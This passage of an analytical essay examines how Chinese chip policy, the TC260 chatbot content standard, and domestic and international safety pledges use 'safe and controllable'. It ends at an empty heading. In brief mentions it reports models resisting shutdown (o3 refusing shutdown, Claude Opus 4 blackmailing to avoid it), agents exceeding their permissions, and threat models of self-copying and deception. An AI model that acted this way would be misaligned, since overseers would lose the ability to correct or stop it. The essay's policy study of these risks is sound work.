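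A year later, on 17 September 2026, Xu said that Chinese AI may not yet have reached the stage of the "*anquan* risks" (安全風險) that leading American companies describe, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】華為：中國AI開發水平暫未面臨美企所指安全風險階段* (2026). *Anquan* means safety here, since the report opens with American warnings about systems that bypass safeguards or become hard to control. Xu thought that American companies, with their enormous computing power, might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not yet feel. In the same speech, he admitted that Huawei could not make enough AI equipment to meet demand in China.

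The equipment is also less Chinese than the label suggests. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the main pieces of silicon in the chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. The dies could be used in both the 910B and its successor, the 910C. A model trained on such chips used a Chinese design, but Huawei could not count on getting more dies from TSMC. Epoch AI names high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

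### Other models on Chinese chips

At the X2.6 launch, Liu said that only Spark was trained wholly on Chinese computing power and that all the others used Nvidia. This is doubtful, because the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on 30 June 2026, and 中财网's *国产算力训练突破 AI安全成新风口* (2026) says Meituan did both its main training and its inference on 50,000 Chinese chips. Liu might dispute this claim, which Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* counts among those that need testing, but he needs to address it.

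DeepSeek's experience supports Liu better. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* cites three people familiar with the matter, who said that the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after its success in January 2025. Repeated technical failures kept it from training its next model on them, so it used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei chips for inference. Global Times reports that in 2026 a team led by a Shenzhen institute completed the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the Ascend 910C. Post-training refines an existing model, so this was an advance but did not meet Liu's test.

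The supply of domestic hardware keeps growing. In July 2026, the computer maker Sugon showed a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the first cluster of that size produced domestically in China.

### What state buyers might reward

In March 2025 Liu, a deputy in the national legislature, asked for subsidies for companies that train large models on Chinese chips. He also wanted more support for state-owned enterprises to prioritize such models when buying, as China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports. His request suggests that state companies were not yet doing this as much as he wished.

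The wording would have favoured iFlytek over Chinese competitors as well as foreign ones. A preference for Chinese models would include DeepSeek's, but a preference for models developed on Chinese chips would count against any Chinese company that trained its models on Nvidia chips. Liu says every Chinese AI company except his own did so. The bank quotas of 2014 would have reduced the foreign equipment that banks themselves used, whereas this proposal concerns the equipment a supplier used to develop its product.

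iFlytek has much to gain from public customers. Liu named state-owned enterprises, schools, hospitals and the courts as places where Spark performs better than its test scores suggest, and told Blue Whale News that the company picks the best government customers (优选G端), putting off those that may not pay. Brokers see the same opportunity. 中财网's *AI安全红线触发 国产算力安全双轮驱动* (2026), a digest for investors, reports their view that geopolitics and demands for data sovereignty are pushing government, finance and energy towards a *zizhu kekong* security base. That is a sales forecast, and a weaker kind of evidence than a purchasing rule, but it explains why a company would want the label.

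### From domestic supply to safety

Independence from foreign suppliers plainly contributes to *anquan* if the word means national security. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six risks that AI poses to China. One was that "relevant countries" use entity lists and technology controls to hold others back, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸官方稱 美加劇AI科技失衡*. The Chinese engineers Wang, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究*. They list supply chain risk among the challenges for the country's computing power, along with hardware limits, software dependence, energy and network attacks, and recommend a *zizhu kekong* industrial chain.

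The argument goes wrong when it moves from how AI is supplied to how it behaves. The investors' digest makes this mistake in two paragraphs that begin with American companies signing a safety agreement and reports of agents exceeding their permissions, and end with the case for Chinese suppliers. An agent that exceeds its permissions on an Nvidia chip would also do so on an Ascend chip, because the behaviour comes from the model and the software around it. Buying from Chinese suppliers removes one possible attacker, a foreign government with influence over the supplier, but it does not show that the model follows instructions or that anyone can stop it.

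Liu and Xu could make a better reply using Liu's definition. Suppose a hospital's model has a dangerous fault that no filter can catch, so its maker has to retrain it. The maker may be unable to do so if a foreign government can withhold its chips. If it distilled the model from someone else's, it may not even know where the fault came from. Keeping a model under control over several years would then require independence, though independence alone would not be enough.

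I think that is right but incomplete, because American laboratories can buy Nvidia's best chips and still warn that their systems may escape their safeguards. Being able to retrain a model doesn't help a company that doesn't know how to make it follow instructions. If, as Xu's own remarks suggest, Chinese developers have yet to meet these dangers because they lack computing power, a successful domestic chip industry will bring the dangers closer. Xu seems to accept this, since he urged developers to speed up until they could feel the risks themselves, and said that only then could they guard against them properly.

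### The three questions

Liu wants China, more than iFlytek itself, to control the chips, algorithms, data and training capacity needed to make the next AI model. The danger he sees is a foreign cut-off, which Xi also had in mind when he asked for *zizhu kekong* hardware and software in April 2025. iFlytek now depends on Chinese chipmakers instead of foreign ones, and they cannot yet meet demand. Liu's definition does not cover Chinese suppliers that fail their customers, whereas the 2018 standard protected users from suppliers of any nationality. For a model that misbehaves, Liu relies on confirmation steps and human review, which would be just as necessary if Nvidia were free to sell him everything it makes.

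## Chatbot rules since 2023: control over what a model says

Chinese companies can explain *kekong* to customers and shareholders more or less as they like, but they have much less freedom with *anquan*. Before iFlytek or any other company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to test the model's answers and report the results to the authorities, regardless of which chips it used for training. The tests have pass marks, and most check whether the model produces prohibited or harmful content.

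### The 2023 measures

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), which the CAC and six other departments issued on 10 July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a model that a bank builds only for its own staff.

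A provider has the legal responsibility of a producer of online content (网络信息内容生产者责任), so it is responsible for what its chatbot says much as a publisher is for an article. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from generating it, remove it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. If a customer uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that customer and report the matter.

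Under Article 17, a provider must also carry out an *anquan* assessment (安全评估) and file its algorithm with the authorities (备案) if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力), a description that would fit almost any general chatbot. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, call these the core requirements for such products in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an early analysis of the two procedures. They also report that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, before the measures took effect. The store told the developers that they lacked the necessary licence and cited earlier rules on synthetic media.

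The wording of Article 17 comes from the regulation of news. In October 2017 the CAC published *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定*, a rule on assessing new technology in online news services. The rule already graded technology by its influence on public opinion and its capacity to mobilise people. It required news services adding new technology to have *anquan kekong* technical safeguards (安全可控的技术保障措施), and the same sentence forbade them to publish or spread prohibited information. Here the slogan refers to content security. The news service controls its technology, the CAC and its local offices organise the assessment, and the danger is that banned material will reach the public.

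The 2023 measures do not use the slogan. For chips, software, computing power and data they prefer the Cybersecurity Law's phrase, *anquan kexin* (安全可信).

### From training data to filing

The measures do not explain how to carry out the assessment. TC260 supplied the details in a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), released on 29 February 2024. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, says it sets a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The committee then developed the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

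Neither text is formally compulsory. Jia Kai, a scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who is also listed among the drafters, wrote in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that the 2024 document was not mandatory and that its effect would depend on how regulators and companies used it. But under the document, providers were to follow its assessment method and submit the report when they filed. A company that preferred other methods had to prove they worked equally well.

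Under the current standard, a company must first screen its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company checks a random sample for "illegal and unhealthy information" (违法不良信息). If more than 5 percent of the sample contains such information, the company may not use the source. The company repeats the check after collecting the data, then filters everything it intends to use. In the final inspection, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.

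The company must also keep question banks and a keyword list. The list must have at least 10,000 keywords, and the company must update it every week. It must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks under "core socialist values" and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500.

A bank of at least 2,000 test questions has to cover all 31 risks in the standard, every language the service supports and every type of output. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The company updates all three banks monthly.

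The second refusal bank is meant to stop companies from silencing a chatbot on every delicate subject. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model that refuses to discuss Chinese history at all could fail. It has to discuss the subject without producing anything on the list of risks, which requires more control over the model than banning the topic would.

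After launch, the company must keep screening what users type and employ enough people to monitor the service. It must also repeat the assessment after every important update and publish a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. Under Article 19 of the measures, inspectors can ask it to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithm works.

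### One model, four tests

Suppose a company tests a new text chatbot with the smallest samples the standard allows. The results below are invented, but the pass marks are real.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check the answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 926 clean answers (92.6%) | Pass |
| Software checks the answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 912 clean answers (91.2%) | Pass |
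| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 282 refusals (94.0%) | Fail |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 12 refusals (4.0%) | Pass |

The model refuses 282 questions in the third test, three fewer than it needs. It has to meet every mark, so it fails this part of the assessment. The engineers retrain it to be more cautious, and it now refuses 291 of the 300 dangerous questions, or 97 percent. But it also refuses 18 of the 300 harmless ones, or 6 percent, and the limit is 15. The engineers must now teach it to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones.

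A 90 percent pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but it applies to what the model produces before any other processing (未经其他处理的原生内容), so a company cannot pass by filtering the output of a badly trained model. The company can still add filters before launch, and has good reason to. Article 4 of the measures bans the worst content outright, so even one such answer from a chatbot that passed the test could break the law.

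The pass marks are also averages over all the risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions contained only the minimum of 50 on inciting subversion, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a company controls any one risk, though no sensible company would rely on this, since a single such answer could lead a regulator to intervene. The company can also write the questions and mark the answers itself, which gives it some room to make the test easier.

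### Thirty-one risks under one heading

All 31 risks appear in an appendix titled "Main *anquan* risks of training data and generated content" (训练数据及生成内容的主要安全风险). Its five categories closely follow the five points of Article 4 of the 2023 measures.

| Category | Risks | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, other banned content |
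| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other kinds |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, breaching business ethics, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition, other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, misuse of a person's likeness, damage to reputation or honour, breaches of privacy, misuse of personal information, other violations |
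| Failure to meet the needs of particular services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate content and content that is no help to the user |

The last category applies to services such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. A medical chatbot therefore presents an *anquan* risk if it gives a harmless but useless answer, as it does if it calls for the overthrow of the socialist system. English speakers would describe the useless answer as a matter of product quality, and the call for overthrow as one of censorship or state security.

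In every category the state sets the rule and the company does the filtering. Depending on the category, the rule protects the party's leaders, ethnic minorities, rival companies with trade secrets, people whose photographs have been misused, or patients. Only some of the content that companies must filter out is political.

### What changed, and the sentence on long-term risks

The main thresholds did not change between 2024 and 2025, but some of the related duties did. The 2024 document required a company that built its service on another company's model to choose one already filed with the authorities. It also barred the use of officially blocked information as training data, directed companies to guide models towards "positive" content (积极正向内容), and required three responsible people to sign the assessment report. The 2025 standard omits all of these clauses. It also lets each company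 decide how many prohibited inputs lead to a user's suspension, whereas the 2024 document set the limit at three in a row or five in a day.

Dropping a clause from the standard does not necessarily free companies from the duty, since other laws may impose it. The 2023 measures, for example, still require companies to use data and foundation models from lawful sources.

The 2024 document also asked companies to assess whether their supply of chips, software and computing power would remain continuous and stable, which is the danger that worries iFlytek's chairman. The May 2024 draft of the national standard kept this clause, but the drafters removed it from the final version. They added regular checks for backdoors in models and rules for models that run on a user's own device. A model on a phone needs a module that checks its output against a keyword list, keeps logs and updates the list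 when the phone is online. The small local models that iFlytek recommends for keeping data private would therefore still be subject to the state's content rules. CSET, which translated the standard in 2026, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

The most interesting deletion on the subject of human control is a single sentence from the general provisions of the 2024 document. It directed companies to watch for the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself (欺骗人类、自我复制、自我改造). It also mentioned the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) has the passage in English.

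The sentence was a late addition, absent from the general provisions of the October 2023 draft, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). By May 2024, the overview of the draft national standard no longer included it. The final text contains neither the sentence nor the words *kekong* and *shikong* ("out of control").

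Even in 2024, no test accompanied the sentence. None of the 31 risks concerned a model that deceives its operators or copies itself, so a company could have passed every test without examining either possibility. TC260 covered loss of control in its separate risk framework that September, so the deletion doesn't prove that it had lost interest. But the text companies use to prepare their filings now contains no requirement about loss of control.

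### How companies describe the work

Clear examples of a company using *anquan kekong* for this compliance work are hard to find. Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, uses similar wording in its 2025 white paper on the *anquan* of generative AI (*生成式AI安全白皮书*). In a statement of its position on AI *anquan* (AI安全主张), the company promises a "trusted, controllable and compliant" (可信、可控、合规) cloud platform for AI.

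The white paper advises business customers to manage models, data, permissions and compliance audits in one engineering system instead of as scattered trials. The customer is meant to use Volcano Engine's tools to control how models and data move through its business. The table of contents lists dangers including breaches of regulation and data privacy, as well as the risks of generative AI itself. Although the state wrote the rules, the white paper uses "controllable" mainly to sell a cloud service.

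The state can also be the customer. Huanqiu published an account of how the security company Yongxin Zhicheng (永信至诚) examined a provincial government's AI assistant before its launch in 2025, "to ensure *anquan* and content compliance" (确保安全与内容合规). The company uses one model to test another for prohibited content, factual errors, data leaks and weakness under attack. It also puts similar questions to a model at different times and in different settings to see whether the answers stay compliant. The provincial government wants control of a chatbot that will speak on its behalf, and an invented office address may be as embarrassing as a political mistake. The account is promotional, so it is better evidence of what such customers want to buy than of how well the tests work.

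数世咨询, a Chinese security consultancy, found that demand for products that protect large models began to grow quickly in 2025, mainly because of compliance. It expects ordinary business needs to matter more in future. The consultancy interviewed the companies that sell these products, which have an interest in describing a booming market. But the finding is consistent with the rules, under which any public chatbot in China needs keyword lists and question banks, whether or not its maker worries about other AI risks.

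### China Media Project's criticism

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, argues that foreigners are too quick to see their own idea of AI safety in Chinese documents. Its researcher Alex Colville accepts that the 2025 standard protects ordinary users in places, but thinks it puts the regime's political security first. He considers parts of the official Chinese idea of safety unsafe by the standards of freer societies, because they help a government shape public opinion.

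His best evidence is a set of sample questions. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write them, and their makers marketed them as a supplement to it. The questions test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, or Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. In these questions, academic research and public art can count as terrorism and extremism. Companies write their own question banks, so they need not copy these examples, but a cautious company would pay attention to them.

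Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government initiatives. He used R1 through OpenRouter, an outside provider, which suggests that DeepSeek had trained this behaviour into the model rather than only filtering answers on its own website. One question is a small test, but the answers are what one would expect from the rules. Ethnic groups and culture are among the subjects a model must not refuse to discuss, and bland praise of the government avoids both a refusal and a political offence.

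Colville overstates the contrast between the required test questions and ordinary ones about suicide or radicalisation. The standard lists the promotion of terrorism and extremism as a risk, with at least 50 test questions, and harm to physical or mental health as another, with at least 20. A chatbot that encouraged a user to kill himself would fail the question. But Colville's complaint is partly right, because the bank of questions a model should refuse has to cover only the first two categories, core socialist values and discrimination. A company could meet that minimum without including any requests for suicide methods.

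The minimum numbers give a rough idea of the drafters' priorities. They total 1,130 test questions, with 400 on core socialist values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. The three most plainly political risks (subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism) account for 150, or about 13 percent. Companies choose the subjects of the remaining 870 questions in the bank, so the real share may be much higher. The keyword list gives more weight to politics than the test questions do, with twice as many words required for each risk under core socialist values as for each kind of discrimination.

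Much of the standard has nothing to do with politics. Parents must be able to limit their children's use of a service, and the setting that keeps a user's input out of the training data must be no more than four clicks away. Companies must get consent before training on personal information, provide a channel for complaints, and keep backups in case the service fails. They must also check for software vulnerabilities and monitor for attacks. Most of these duties would be familiar to regulators in other countries.

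Other specialists describe the rules as more mixed than Colville does. CSET judged that the May 2024 draft mainly targeted content the Communist Party finds objectionable, but its examples run from criticism of the party's monopoly on power to pornography, bullying and copyright infringement. CSET's translation of a companion draft on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that "safety" in the draft covers physical safety and disinformation as well as censorship. The scholars Zou and Zhang likewise describe the 2023 measures as dealing with various risks, particularly content risks.

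The China Media Project is therefore right that content control is central to the binding sense of *anquan*, and that most foreign safety work has no equivalent to the political part of that control. But most of the work of meeting the standard is not political, so it would be wrong to call the whole standard political censorship.

Ten of the 17 companies that signed a joint pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024 also contributed to the standard, and Colville takes this as a sign that the standard reflects what they meant in the pledge. This inference is weak because the standard doesn't test whether people can stop a model that resists them, so a company that wanted to promise that would have had to do so in another document.

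## Safety pledges signed by Zhipu and other companies, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 Chinese companies have also signed voluntary pledges on AI *anquan*, which can cover dangers that the content standard leaves out. The most explicit text on AI escaping human control is a statement that Zhang Peng (张鹏), the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu (智谱), signed in Beijing in March 2024. The December 2024 pledge, which has the most Chinese signatories, mentions this danger in two words, and the next version omitted them.

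### The Beijing red lines

Zhang signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from AI. The statement warns of catastrophe from "misuse and loss of control" and proposes five red lines.

Three of the lines concern loss of control. Developers should not build a system that can copy or improve itself unless people expressly agree to this and take part in it. No system should unduly increase its own power and influence. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. The line on weapons of mass destruction concerns misuse. The line on cyberattacks rules out systems that can autonomously carry out seriously damaging attacks. It could concern either misuse or loss of control,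 since a criminal might order the attack or the system might start it unprompted.

The lines on self-copying and deception apply to what a system is able to do, so it can cross them without having harmed anyone. Suppose Zhipu ran a coding agent on a server that also held the agent's weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the agent could copy them to another machine without anyone's approval, it would cross the line even if it had never tried to. The signatories wanted developers to use experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines.

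*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' website, lists the signatories as individuals and gives their employers. Li Hang (李航), head of research at ByteDance, and Tian Tian (田天), chief executive of RealAI, also signed in Beijing. Ya-Qin Zhang, who had talked about hackers taking over cars when he was Baidu's president in 2018, signed too. He had since moved to Tsinghua University and helped to convene the dialogues. The signatures did not bind any company, but senior people at Chinese AI companies had now endorsed a specific meaning of "loss of control".

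Tang Jie (唐杰), Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the IDAIS statement in Venice in September 2024. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a Chinese account of the meeting, reports the statement's warning that misuse or *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") of AI systems (人工智能系统的滥用或失控) could have catastrophic consequences for all humanity. The warning lists misuse separately, so *shikong* has a narrower meaning there than in TC260's 2025 framework, which also applies the word to weapons knowledge.

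The Shanghai statement of July 2025 is more exact still, because its Chinese title specifies human control: it refers to ensuring the "alignment and human control" (对齐与人类控制) of advanced AI systems. The scientists presented it to senior executives of Chinese technology companies. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, they turned to misuse. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that attackers with limited skills might within a year have some of the cyber methods now available only to states.

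### What Zhipu accepted in Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of a safety pledge at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models come to them. If a company cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government said in its announcement that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted this duty too. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025.

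The commitments do not mention loss of control. The word "controls" occurs once, in a phrase about protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Companies decide which severe risks to set thresholds for, with advice from governments and other trusted parties. A company could therefore set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, leave out self-copying, and still satisfy the text.

The Beijing statement describes loss of control but gives Zhipu no duties. The Seoul commitments do, but they let Zhipu choose which risks they cover, so they would apply to loss of control only if Zhipu set a threshold for something like self-copying or deception in its own safety framework.

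Sources disagree about whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. In November 2025, a table in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* listed Zhipu, under its international name Z.ai, as having published a framework that it was still implementing. Zhipu may have published a framework between those dates, or the institute may have counted a document that Elmgren, Singer and Guest thought insufficient. The table records only that a framework exists and how far the company has implemented it, so it is not evidence that Zhipu has a threshold for a system escaping control.

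More Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025, when the British government updated the list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named MiniMax among them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counts three Chinese signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories worldwide and 12 companies that have published a frontier AI safety policy.

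### The six clauses of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (人工智能安全承诺) on 24 December 2024. This was a domestic pledge sponsored by the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The signatories included Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek, Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. These companies had used "controllable" in very different ways, so a common text might have shown what they agreed on.

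The table follows the English version of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). For the first five clauses, it adds the Chinese headings from the July 2025 successor, whose English text repeats those clauses almost word for word.

| Clause | Chinese heading | What the company promises | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 设置安全团队或组织架构 (set up an *anquan* team or structure) | Put someone in charge, set risk baselines, take precautions when releasing open models | Any risk the company identifies |
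| II | 开展模型安全测试 (test models for *anquan*) | Attack its own models before release, and test their reasoning and their performance in fields such as medicine and finance | Weaknesses and errors |
| III | 保障训练数据和业务数据安全 (protect the *anquan* of training and business data) | Detect poisoned data, encrypt business data, restrict access | Tampering and leaks |
| IV | 提升基础设施安全 (improve infrastructure *anquan*) | Monitor hardware and software, simulate intrusions, plan for emergencies | Intrusion and breakdown |
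| V | 增强模型透明度 (make models more transparent) | Tell the public what a model can do, its limits and its risks | Users who trust it too much |
| VI | (English only) "frontier safety and security research" | Study bias, discrimination or "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Unclear |

Clause I comes closest to a Seoul threshold. Companies are to set "*anquan* risk baselines that fit actual needs" (符合实际需求的安全风险基线) and plan how they would respond to risks, but nothing requires them to stop developing a model that falls short of the baseline.

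Clause II requires red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The Seoul text also requires red-teaming, but for "severe and novel threats". The Chinese clause focuses on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could carry out every test the clause mentions without checking whether a model deceives its testers.

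Clause III is about preventing leaks. In the Chinese text, a model must not "illegally output" (非法输出) trade secrets, users' private information or documents that users have uploaded. The English version has a separate sentence, "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models", which readers could easily take to be about censorship or about a model acting without permission. None of the clauses mentions prohibited political content, although a company could test for it under clause II.

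Only clause VI mentions controllability. In it, the companies promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents based on large models and in embodied intelligence (AI with a body, such as a robot), and to share what they find. They do not promise to keep agents under control. The original Chinese is probably *bu kekong* (不可控, "not controllable"), since a translator would normally render *shikong* as "loss of control". The phrase would cover both an agent that copies itself to another server and a warehouse robot that ignores the stop button. It follows "potential biases, discrimination", which suggests a list of ways new products can go wrong.

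Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, and their shared vocabulary of red-teaming and transparency supports this view. He notes that the Seoul text centres on red lines and thresholds, whereas the Chinese text says more about data, infrastructure and open models. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to drive growth. The two texts set out similar procedures, but the Seoul procedures are meant to address severe risks, which the Chinese text hardly mentions.

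The exact wording of the pledges may affect later regulation. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance, in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### "Misuse" replaces "uncontrollable"

The successor, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), appeared on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It rewrites the sixth clause and adds a seventh on international cooperation. CnAISDA is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job is to represent China abroad, and that it does not seem designed to test models itself.

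CAICT, which led the drafting, announced that the framework now covered preventing frontier AI risks. Elmgren and colleagues also saw slightly more emphasis on these risks. But the new clause VI defines them as misuse (滥用风险, translated as "abuse" in the official English), and the phrase "uncontrollable elements" is gone. Clause VI therefore covers only one of the two dangers IDAIS had identified, misuse and loss of control.

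The seven Chinese clauses use *anquan* 22 times and never use *kekong* or *shikong*. The character for control, 控, appears only in other words, and no clause calls for a company to control a model. Companies are to keep a hold on (把控) the accuracy of training data, control access (访问控制) to business data, and share their experience in preventing and controlling (防控) risks.

The network's founding document, from February 2025, had already used stronger language, calling for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

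The English title changed from "Safety Commitments" to "Security and Safety Commitments", while the Chinese title kept its single *anquan*. The English version of clause VII translates *anquan zhili* (安全治理, "*anquan* governance") as "safety, security and governance", listing three subjects instead of one. The Chinese preamble says that self-discipline is the key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), but the English version refers to the trust of "the international community".

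It is also unclear whether companies were meant to sign the new text. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and others were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. A reader replied beneath their article that the framework was only a plan for future work and that no company had yet signed it. The preamble partly supports the reader's claim, since it lists the network's members, which are research bodies, as the initiators. Six months later, CAICT was still counting signatures on the December 2024 text.

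### What the signatories have published

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge. According to Concordia AI, CAICT wanted details of their safety teams and test data, and encouraged them to share their methods of assessing risk. It pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* ("Blue book on AI *anquan* governance"), from January 2026, reports that 22 companies had signed by then. In July 2025, 18 of them had disclosed a total of 43 practices, or about 2.4 each. These included team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures, all of which concern how a company manages its own product.

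The blue book's individual examples are similar. iFlytek searches its training platform and web interfaces for flaws that would let an intruder in, and Tencent has a tool that scans AI components for vulnerabilities. When CAICT, a Chinese think tank in close contact with Chinese companies, discusses models that appear to comply while breaking the rules, all the methods it cites come from foreign organisations, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and the British evaluator Apollo Research. Chinese companies may do such work without CAICT citing it.

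Even "red line" (红线) has a different meaning here. CAICT's example of red lines and bottom lines (红线底线) is Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. Its example for frontier risks, which come under a separate heading, is OpenAI's framework, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to act autonomously. A reader who knew only the Beijing statement would probably misunderstand a report that Alibaba had set red lines for its AI.

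CAICT uses the slogan *anquan kekong* (安全可控) in at least three ways. Most banks run AI on their own premises to keep technology bought from outside *anquan kekong* (为确保外部采购技术安全可控). The wording recalls the 2014 rules, but the aim here is to protect data and privacy. Ant Group filters the output of a financial assistant to make it more *anquan kekong* (生成内容安全可控).

CAICT also uses the slogan to introduce a passage on more capable models, which it says are creating "*anquan kekong* problems" (安全可控难题). The passage first covers factual errors and bias, then unpredictable abilities and "uncontrollable behaviour" (行为不可控), and then models that refuse to shut down. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 refused in 7 of 100 tests, and tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown.

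Here *anquan kekong* plainly includes human control of a system that resists it. CAICT thanks Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile, all signatories, for help with the report. The companies may not agree with everything in it, but the bodies they work with clearly use the slogan in this sense. Those bodies also use it in the other two senses, so a quotation of the slogan from this report needs a page number to show which sense is meant.

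Research papers give a different kind of evidence, because researchers have to define the problem they are solving. Concordia highlighted a selection of seven technical papers from early 2025, including one from a signatory. In that paper, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy found that a debate between two strong models can help a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Controlling a system more capable than its overseers requires a method of this kind, and the researchers could work on it without using the slogan "safe and controllable."

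The most detailed Chinese work on these risks came from outside the companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. TC260 has also written about these risks directly. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the committee on whether AI's progress might exceed "human anticipation and control". TC260 also listed autonomous disobedience and deception among the risks of models, but neither risk appears in either version of the companies' domestic pledge.

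### The three questions

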